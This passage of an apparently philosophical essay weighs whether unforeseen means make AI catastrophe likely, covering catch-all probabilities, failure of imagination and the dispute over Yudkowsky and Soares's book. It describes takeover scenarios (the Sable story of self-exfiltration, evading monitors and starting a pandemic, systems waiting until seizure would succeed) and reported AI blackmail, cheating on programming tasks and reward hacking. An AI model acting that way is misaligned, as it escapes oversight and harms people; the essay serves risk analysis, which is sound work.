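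Suppose she had given the catch-all, "something else", a prior probability of 1%. Its probability after the five positives depends on how likely they would be if "something else" were true. If they would be certain, as with contaminated strips, the catch-all's probability rises to about 98%. If every sequence of positives and negatives would be equally likely, it rises to about 66%. If five positives would have only a one-in-a-million chance, it falls below 0.01%. She cannot choose among these figures, because "something else" covers all these cases and many more.

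Wenmackers and Romeijn think there is no sensible way to choose the 1% either. Scientists set the prior of an ordinary hypothesis partly by comparing the theory behind it with rival theories, but the catch-all has no theory behind it. They therefore leave both numbers as unknowns. The inspector can still work out that a careless kitchen is now about 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, since the unknowns cancel in the ratio, but she can't work out how probable either is. She could get definite probabilities by setting the catch-all's prior to zero, but then no evidence could raise it.

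The same thing happens when engineers estimate the risk from a confined AI system. They may be able to estimate the probability of a leak through each route on list K and add these up, but the total leaves out every other route. A clean record is also hard to interpret, because the engineers don't know whether a leak by an unlisted route would show up in it. Suppose they put the chance of a secret leak through the network cable at 5%, and the chance of one by some unlisted means at 5% too. If the traffic log would reveal a leak through the cable 95% of the time, a clean log cuts the chance of such a leak to about 0.3%. The chance of an unlisted leak falls to the same figure if the log would reveal it equally often, but rises slightly, to 5.2%, if it would leave no trace in the log.

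Leaving the unknowns blank can also mean losing a guarantee. Given enough evidence, an ordinary Bayesian's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis, provided it was on the list from the start. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that this guarantee fails for people who add hypotheses as they go by Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules. They offer different rules that preserve a version of it. Even so, somebody has to think of the true hypothesis at some point, and for a means of the third grade, that might happen too late.

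### What people can know about the unlisted

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that philosophers have given up on the catch-all too easily. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and has heard of novels and poetry collections but never of short stories. If the giver is an enthusiast for experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else, although he couldn't say what. A person can therefore know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. She adds that some listed hypotheses are no easier to deal with, since a scientist may understand two theories perfectly well and have no idea which of them the evidence favours.

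This seems right, so the estimate has to rest on evidence, most obviously how often people's lists have been incomplete before.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has made the best-known argument from that record. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. Philosophers call this *eliminative inference*, and it is reliable only if the true theory was among the candidates. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

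In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford (2001) argues that the evidence available at a given time has repeatedly supported some theory nobody had thought of as well as it supported the accepted one. He calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. In 1800, for instance, the measurements that supported Newton's theory of gravity would have supported Einstein's just as well, but no one could have listed Einstein's. Earlier philosophers had tried to show that every theory has rivals that would fit all possible evidence equally well. Stanford thought they had few convincing examples and didn't need them, because a rival need only fit the evidence available at the time.

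An engineer who concludes that a system can't get a message out because she has blocked every route is making an eliminative inference, so the problem applies to her too. But Stanford's record of missed theories doesn't give her the probability that she has missed a route. *Thinking the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes his argument as an induction from every domain and period of science, and it isn't obvious that a failure in 17th-century chemistry is good evidence about computer engineering now. A new theory also doesn't always bring a new means of action. Replacing Newton's gravity with Einstein's, for example, gave nobody a new way out of a locked room. But people also overlook means of the first grade without being wrong about any theory. The rate at which engineers miss routes could therefore be much higher or much lower than the rate at which scientists have missed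 theories.

Economists study the same condition, which they call *unawareness*. Someone unsure whether it will rain can take an umbrella, but someone unaware of a danger takes no precaution against it. De Canson discusses *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, people who become aware of a new possibility should give it a probability without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If an engineer thought a leak through the cable twice as likely as a leak through the staff, she should still think so after learning of another route.

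Wenmackers and Romeijn defend the rule, but several philosophers reject it, and a simple case illustrates why. A detective thinks the butler and the gardener equally likely to have entered a locked study. Then he realizes the study might have a hidden door to the garden. He has no evidence of one, but the possibility alone makes the gardener the more likely suspect. If becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of old ones, an engineer with an incomplete list of routes may be wrong about which of her *known* routes most needs guarding.

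In later work, Karni and Vierø modelled people who expect to learn of outcomes they can't yet imagine, and showed how to infer from their choices how likely they think this is. For example, a firm that pays extra to insure against all losses, instead of only listed ones, shows that it takes the unlisted ones seriously. But its choices are evidence only of what it believes, which could be badly wrong.

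### A number from past surprises

The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the record of past cases to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. It is the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has recorded 200 occasions on which an AI system got round a restriction, and 30 of them were the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%.

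The estimate works because any case in the record can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. It would be of a new kind only if no other case in the record were of that kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. If kind *i* has probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that it appears exactly once in *n* cases is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Summing this over all the kinds and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the chance that the last case is of a kind missing from the *n* − 1 cases before it. The estimate is therefore right on average, although nobody has listed the kinds or knows how many there are.

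So there is sometimes a principled way to give unlisted possibilities a probability. But the proof assumes that every case comes independently from the same source, with the same values of *p* throughout. A biologist counting butterflies in one wood over one summer can nearly meet this condition, but someone studying a self-improving system can't, because the source changes as the system improves.

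Suppose all 200 cases came from one version of the system. In half of its cases, the next version gets round restrictions in the old ways, and in the other half it uses ways its predecessor could not have managed. The chance that its first case will be new is then 57.5% (half of 15% plus half of 100%), but the estimate from the record is still 15%. More data corrects the error only slowly. If six of the next ten cases are new and all different, the estimate rises to 36/210 at most, or about 17%. The laboratory could use only the ten recent cases, which would give an estimate between 60% and 100%, depending on how many of the other four used a method that appears only once among the ten. By then, six unforeseen cases have already occurred, any of which might have been serious, and the system may have changed again.

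The estimate could still be useful for a version of the system that engineers have frozen and run under fixed conditions. It would cover only the cases that people noticed, and it would depend on how finely they sorted them, since broader categories leave fewer kinds that appear only once. It would also fail if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test. The 15% is the chance that the next case will be new, not the chance that it will be harmful.

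### Failure of imagination

Outside philosophy and statistics, people often express the worry with the phrase "failure of imagination", which is associated with the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, finds that the attacks revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

Contrary to what the phrase suggests, people had already thought of flying a hijacked airliner into a building. The Commission found that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1998 US intelligence agencies received an unconfirmed report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. A year later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included a suicide hijacking among their scenarios, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance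 to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

The method was already on the list, but with too low a probability, so a catch-all for unlisted methods would not have helped. Go experts made a similar mistake about AlphaGo's Move 37. The aviation analysts reasoned soundly from the assumption that the hijackers wanted to bargain, but that assumption was wrong. Anyone who predicts an AI system's actions from its assumed goal could make the same mistake.

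More imagination alone might not have helped before the 9/11 attacks. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to routinely imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, work out the signs of the most dangerous plans, look for those signs, and prepare defences. It believed that anyone who had studied aircraft attacks from the enemy's side would soon have noticed that the attackers needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. An FBI agent in Arizona did warn headquarters that al Qaeda was using flight schools.

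The routine is a good way to find overlooked cases of known kinds. It is much less useful against a method that relies on undiscovered facts, because nobody can say what signs to look for unless the method needs something that familiar methods also need, such as money or computing power.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, applied the phrase to AI before Congress in July 2026. In testimony quoted in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), he said that before the 2001 attacks the government had dismissed an unfamiliar danger and had not put together what its separate agencies knew. He said AI "presents, in its own way, a similar kind of challenge" because the technology is advancing faster than institutions are adapting and private companies hold the most important data. His examples of AI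 misuse included automated cyberespionage and ransomware, according to IANS's *US warned China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat* (2026).

Buchanan argues that governments may fail to act on familiar dangers, ones that somebody already knows about. This argument would be just as good if premise 3 were false, so people are wrong to quote it as support for the claim that a superintelligence could act through means beyond human imagination.

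Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) doubts that a lack of imagination was the main problem even in 2001. US agencies had tracked two of the future hijackers, lost them, and missed four apparent opportunities that year to renew the search. The article also criticizes the committee's report for naming no specific measure that would prevent an AI disaster. This criticism is partly about the committee, but anyone who warns of a danger and can't describe its route will have trouble telling officials what to do about it.

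### Precautions against the unlisted

Bostrom advises working on the system's goals and treating restrictions on what it can do as a temporary supplement at best. Good goals would protect people on every route, including those nobody has listed, which no amount of blocking known routes can do.

But engineers would have to know that their work on goals had succeeded, and they would probably decide that it had by ruling out the bad goals they could think of. The engineers who trained the imaginary robot that painted its maze red had not thought of the goal it turned out to have. Work on goals therefore also leaves a catch-all category, which holds unforeseen motives instead of unforeseen routes. That is a good reason to keep the restrictions, which may hold in some cases where the work on goals has failed.

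Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. His proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong, but the practical advice in it is still sound. A developer who can't show that the catch-all probability is zero should not promise complete safety, but should still try to reduce the danger. Cutting the chance of disaster from 1% a year to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years from about 40% to about 5%.

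One way safety engineers have long protected people from faults they did not list is by leaving a margin. A lift may hang from ropes that can carry about ten times the expected load, and the surplus covers rust, a bad batch of steel, a crowd that jumps up and down, and other things the designer never thought of. The designer doesn't need to know the causes because they all overload or weaken the ropes. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is to give it much less access, time and computing power than people think it would need to do harm. It's hard to know how large this margin is, because nobody can measure a superintelligence's abilities the way engineers can weigh a lift.

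Another way is to use several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. If four layers each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance of some event that defeats all of them together, the total chance of failure is just over 1%, and a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly change it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers can reduce this danger by making the layers as different as possible.

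Unlike rust, a system that wants to get past a set of barriers might search for one event that defeats them all, so failure rates from ordinary accidents would understate the risk. Margins and layers are still worth having against such a system, but their record in bridges and power stations doesn't show how well they would work against it.

Someone choosing precautions may not need an exact probability. De Canson suggests it may be worth representing this kind of uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would halve the chance of an unlisted leak that would cost $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever that chance is above 0.2%. An engineer who puts the chance between 1% and 30% should therefore buy it. But if she is choosing whether to build the system at all, and the benefits would justify a 1% risk but not a 30% one, she can't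 decide from the range alone.

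## Whether unpredictability supports a forecast of disaster

Some forecasts are far above the engineer's range of 1% to 30%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Yudkowsky also holds that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, and it isn't obvious that these two beliefs are consistent.

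### Whether ignorance is symmetrical

If people can't predict what a system will do, it seems they can't predict that it will do harm either. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

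Cowen also suggests why people who argue about the subject tend to grow gloomier. It is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a transformed society would work, so destruction seems more likely the longer people discuss it. That may well happen, and it is a good reason to distrust a certainty that grew out of years of debate, but it is not evidence about AI itself.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we can't predict anything". In Alexander's example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, or might want to buy uranium for their reactor. Listing 100 such possibilities, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, does not make the chance of that 1%, because anyone could halve the figure by thinking up another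 100 harmless ones.

Past cases don't settle the matter either. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second estimate is doubtful because descendants can replace their ancestors without killing them, but his point is that choosing either comparison requires an argument.

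He is less convincing when he says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then have to give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, yet their probabilities would add up to 150%. His own estimate of the chance of extinction is 33%, which he attributes to long thought rather than ignorance.

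A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* draws the better lesson that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Such uncertainty counts against Yudkowsky's 99.5% forecast of disaster as much as against a forecast near zero.

The symmetry objection would therefore succeed if the forecast rested on ignorance alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it rests on the superintelligence's goals, and that a club player can likewise expect to lose to a chess engine without foreseeing its moves. But she expects to lose because she knows the engine is trying to win. If it were just as likely to be trying to lose, she couldn't predict the result.

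Suppose a superintelligence would cause disaster only if its goals conflicted with ours and it got its way, and that there is a 10% chance of such a conflict. If it then had a 50% chance of getting its way, the risk of disaster would be 5%. Unforeseen means could raise that risk to at most 10%. So the reply works, but it makes the forecast depend on premise 5, which unpredictability does not support.

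### What almost any goal would call for

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want. They think it hardly matters, because of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A stranger who is about to travel will probably want money, and we can predict this without knowing where he is going. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book against one of its reviewers, quotes a summary by Peter Wildeford that applies the idea to AI. The reasoning is roughly this:

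1. A superintelligence will have some goal that it pursues over a long period.
2. Almost any such goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running, has more resources and faces fewer threats.
3. People use resources that the system could use, and they could switch it off.
4. So unless the system also cares about people, it has a reason to get rid of them, or at least to take away their power.

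A superintelligence could kill people without hating them. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a partly sympathetic review in The Argument, gives examples of how people might die as a side effect. The system might use the oxygen in the atmosphere for another purpose, do work that gives off too much heat, or make sure that nobody builds a rival.

Step 4 gives the system a reason, but other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose a system wants only to make 1,000 car parts and has a 99% chance of doing so by following instructions. If it tries to seize control of the world and fails, people will switch it off and it will make none. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. Now suppose the system wants to make as many parts as possible, and control of the world would let it make a million times as many. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above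 about one in a million.

Instrumental convergence is therefore much more threatening for goals without a limit, and a critic can reasonably ask why training would produce one. But a limited goal isn't complete protection. A superintelligence with many means that people had not foreseen might have a 99.9% chance of seizing control, and then even the maker of 1,000 parts would gain slightly by trying. Premise 5 depends partly on premise 3, because more effective options give a system with a given goal more reason to do harm. The gain in this example is less than one percentage point, so a slight aversion to harming people would outweigh it, but that aversion wouldn't stop a system that stood to gain a millionfold.

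Step 1 is also open to doubt. The Argument's reviewer criticizes the book for assuming, almost without argument, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals. Many people who disagree with Yudkowsky imagine a much better ChatGPT that would help cure cancer by answering questions honestly and have no goals beyond that. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this assumption. But a safe design helps only if companies choose it, and the reviewer also reports that they are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently. Even a system that answers questions in a browser may have to plan its research and work around errors.

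### Whether anyone could test the theory of motives

Step 4 makes an exception for a system that cares about people, and developers train their systems to behave as if they care. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) deny that Yudkowsky and Soares have given evidence that this training will fail. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

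Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that present training methods produce minds with alien preferences, which would kill everyone as a side effect once they were powerful enough. The book supports this claim by analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream, a result nobody could have predicted from the selection. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very reliably come to condemn it too.

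In a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. objects that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly without preventing it. Both observations can be true, because upbringing may predict what people will say is wrong better than what they will do when tempted. An engineer cares mainly about what people will do. Kraus points out another difference from evolution, which had no engineer watching who could pause it, set clever tests and make changes.

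Barnett and colleagues ask that the theory make predictions about existing systems, so that it could turn out to be wrong. They don't require an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. The book's online supplement lists some evidence, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behavior, so the list supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. offers stranger cases, such as a spiral-obsessed personality that GPT-4o developed, which got users to post messages about it on Reddit.

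The dispute over "alien" matters less than either side suggests. Premise 5 requires only that a system's goals conflict with ours, and a very powerful system with a humanlike desire to dominate would meet that condition. Barnett and colleagues make a better point when they say that AI systems rarely act this way. Millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never appeared in training, and almost never find one plotting to kill everyone.

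S.K. replies that no existing system could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. The absence of plots is reassuring only to the extent that the theory of hostile motives predicts weak systems would be caught plotting. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true and assumes that friendly systems would never plot. If hostile but weak systems would be caught plotting 5% of the time, seeing no plot lowers the theory's probability to about 49%. If they would be caught 80% of the time, it lowers it to about 17%. Yudkowsky and Soares have not said which figure they accept, and this is the strongest part of the charge that they can explain anything after the fact.

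Yudkowsky and Soares do have a reason for treating bad behaviour as more informative than good. Developers repeatedly train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so that statement reveals little, whereas a threat appears despite the training. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but a threat shows only that training is imperfect, not that friendliness is a disguise. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most of the possible goals behind friendly behaviour would have bad results if a system pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, on the grounds that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous. Counting motives repeats the error of the 100 starship scenarios, since the number of possible motives does not show how likely each one is.

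The theory would become less credible if systems kept doing what people intended even once they could gain by disobeying, and if researchers who examined their internal workings found the intended goals there. It would become more credible if a system kept an unintended goal across many settings and after attempts to remove it. Such tests are hard to run because recent models can increasingly recognise when their alignment is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged unauthorised messages, partly because of a mistaken belief about how their work would be scored. The incident is better evidence of *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a score instead of the task behind it, than of a plot against humanity. Barnett and colleagues had already counted reward hacking among the plausible risks.

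The claim about means has a different logic. "Some effective option is missing from the engineers' list" is like "some swan is black": one example proves it, but no number of white swans can disprove it. A single case can refute the opposite claim, that the list is complete. A builder who had declared Layzell's circuit board free of unplanned receivers would have made a testable claim, which the evolved radio would have refuted.

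Evidence can still make it less likely that an undiscovered option exists. Suppose 20 teams independently look for a way past a barrier, and each would have a 30% chance of finding one if it existed. If a way exists, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.08%. If they all fail, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a way exists should now think it very unlikely. But the 30% applies only to methods that people are able to find. If a method depends on undiscovered facts, the teams may have no chance of finding it, and their failure would then be no evidence against it. The complaint about untestable claims applies better to this strong form of premise 3, although Barnett and colleagues direct it at something else. Even the strong form is partly testable. If each new generation of systems attacked the same barrier and found fewer surprising ways through than the last,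 that would be evidence that few were left to find.

### From "could" to "will"

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential risk thesis as a speculative hypothesis rather than "a demonstrated probability", which is fair for the strong conclusion. The paper also argues that a financial bubble has inflated the thesis, citing trillions of dollars of investment in hardware that quickly loses its value. But investors can overpay for a technology that works. As The Argument's reviewer says, the dot-com crash did not happen because the internet was unimportant. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a year after the paper, also makes it harder to argue that the investment had produced little capability.

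Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a related criticism in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The paper's subtitle calls such intelligence an illusion that distracts people from governing digital technology. In a Georgia Tech article about the paper, he says that computer scientists are so absorbed in AI's mechanisms and so impressed by its success that they judge its social effects badly. In four decades of studying information technology policy, he had never before seen anyone hail a technology as a harbinger of doom. He may be right about computer scientists, whose training gives them no special knowledge of how institutions respond to danger. That is a reason to discount their confidence about whether people would notice and react (premise 4), but a much weaker reason to doubt what they say about a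 program's abilities.

Three chapters of the 2025 book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. In a review, Kraus finds the story engaging but notes that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything Sable writes. The story shows that Sable *could* get past every obstacle, but a forecast needs to show how likely that is.

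Kraus also doubts that the rest of the world would be as inattentive as it is in the story, where Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when the plague spreads. By the time a mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, outside evaluators had investigated OpenAI's agents and assessed research at Anthropic. Neither inquiry established that the companies' systems were safe, but both make it look less realistic that Sable's makers would neglect testing completely.

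The reviewer at Understanding AI thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson about power from chess. Both players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because their insights were useless without the resources of a state. The reviewer also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution is so complex that nobody could predict its products "no matter how clever you are", yet they guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new forms of life within a week. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, since designing an organism doesn't require predicting what evolution would have made, but the tension does suggest that the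 system would need slow experiments. titotal made a similar argument about the laws of physics.

A chess player facing an engine can run a copy of it and play the copy's moves, which gives her about an even chance. People could ask other AI systems for advice in the same way, so Understanding AI asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best. This is a good objection if only one system has bad goals, but if the same training methods gave all of them bad goals, the adviser might be no more trustworthy than the opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, and Kraus reports their view that the systems might cooperate and leave people out. Kraus answers that even imperfect alignment might prevent such a wide conspiracy.

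The Argument's reviewer accepts the claim about means and says that being a parent makes it obvious. A five-year-old who spills superglue can't guess which clues will give him away, and his plan to shut his parents in their room won't work because he doesn't know what it would take. The comparison illustrates premise 3 well, but parents also own the house, control the money and are much stronger than the child. People would have most of these advantages over a new AI system. The reviewer adds that even a perfect plan for confining a superintelligence would fail if nobody followed it, and that people already run AI-written programs on their own computers without checking them. This is a better reason to expect trouble, and it doesn't depend on unforeseen means.

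Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Sable is only an illustration. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that a few plausible choices make any particular story very unlikely. A story with 20 steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about a 1% chance of coming true. But they think many other stories end the same way. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that it will make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

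An outcome can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. If a system has 50 routes to power, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 92%. But having many routes doesn't make a step they all share more likely. Suppose every route also requires the system to go unnoticed for a year, and the chance of that is 30%. The chance that at least one works then falls to about 28%, and another thousand routes could raise it only to 30%. Every route also requires a system whose goals conflict with ours, so describing a hundred of them would support premise 3 well but add no support for premise 5.

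The probability of the conclusion depends heavily on how likely one judges each of the five premises to be. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore differ tenfold about the conclusion. Someone who gives four of the premises 95% but conflicting goals 10% arrives at about 8%. To reach 99.5% by this argument alone, each premise would need a probability of about 99.9%.

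Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives a result that is easy to manipulate in either direction. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, but a critic who splits each premise in two and gives every half 80% can lower that to 11% without any new evidence. Someone who thinks a premise is 80% likely should give two equally doubtful halves about 89% each. People also forget that each premise's probability should assume the earlier premises are true. The chance that a system could act unnoticed may look like 50% in general, but it is higher if the system already has effective means that nobody has thought of. Multiplying the general figures would then make disaster seem less likely than it is.

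An appeal to unknown means can also shift the burden of proof. A critic describes a safeguard, someone replies that a superintelligence would find a way round it, and the critic then has to prove that it couldn't. This is fair in support of the modest conclusion about what engineers have proved, but not in support of a forecast, because the same reply could be made to any safeguard, however good. If no improvement in safeguards could lower a person's estimate of the chance of disaster, the estimate can't be based on evidence about safeguards.

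Critics can also shift the burden of proof, by treating an unproved danger as no danger. Alexander compares them to the doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question. Neither side can claim that its figure is right until the other disproves it. People's estimates vary widely. *The Problem* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10%, and elsewhere the existential threat at over 50%. The time limit may explain part of the gap, but two such different figures from one expert are hard to treat as measurements.

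Deciding what to do is different from forecasting what will happen. Kraus says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and if so, the danger could be unacceptable even if the strong conclusion is false. Cowen considers the comparison with boarding a plane that may not be able to land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, and he adds that AI could help with other dangers. His answer is a reason to compare AI with realistic alternatives instead of an undisturbed present, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be worse than going ahead.

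### Learning from weaker systems

People made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them and fixing the faults they found. Barnett and colleagues expect the same with AI. They point out that there is a wide range between an agent with no power and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to switch off but could not conquer anyone. They expect AI systems to pass through this range, resisting control in some circumstances and not in others, which will let people learn from what goes wrong. They also argue that language models became far better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and fixed the problems it saw. Collier's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, makes a similar objection and concludes that people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous.

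Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin*, a list of his reasons for pessimism, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Engineers can learn from a system that tries and fails to defeat them, but not from one that succeeds. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. Earlier spaceflights would be useful practice, but people would still have only one chance. The essay agrees that slow progress is better than fast, and says that earlier alignment work would be relevant but probably not enough.

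This reply doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow scenario. Another of their alternative stories has no breakthrough. AI gradually spreads through the economy, people patch each fault as it appears, and things go mostly well until an ordinary Tuesday, when the systems first become able to cut people out by acting together.

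If any system ever becomes able to defeat correction, the important question is whether the first such system would behave differently from the last one that could not. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp difference between the two. If each version is only slightly more capable than the one before, a correction method that worked on the last harmless version seems likely to work on the next.

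A small change in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a system with hostile goals will try to seize control as soon as it has a better than even chance of success, and four successive versions have chances of 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. Engineers would see steady progress and perfect obedience in the first three versions, and then the fourth would try to seize control. S.K. makes the same point without numbers, saying that systems may not bother to try until they know they can succeed.

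The example assumes that the system judges its chances correctly. If it sometimes overestimated them, an earlier version might try too soon and probably fail, which would give people the warning they need. If each of five earlier versions had an independent 30% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is about 83%. Such mistakes are plausible, since the agents of July 2026 acted partly on a false belief. But versions with similar training would tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance could be lower. If engineers removed only the versions that tried too soon, they would also be selecting for versions that judged their chances better.

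After each failed attempt, engineers block the route the system tried, so a later system that gets past them must use a route they had not thought of or had not blocked properly. Gradual progress is therefore a good way to find overlooked routes of known kinds, which weaker systems will probably try first. It offers less protection against a method that depends on facts no earlier system had discovered, because no earlier failure would have revealed that method.

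Correction also requires people to act on what they learn. Kraus writes that disruptions such as job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism could easily come before superintelligence, and that greater public alarm could lead governments to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may rise but play down its importance, arguing that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that assessing this claim would take a book of its own. *Contra Collier on IABIED* says that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but that none has been clear enough to make most of them change course.
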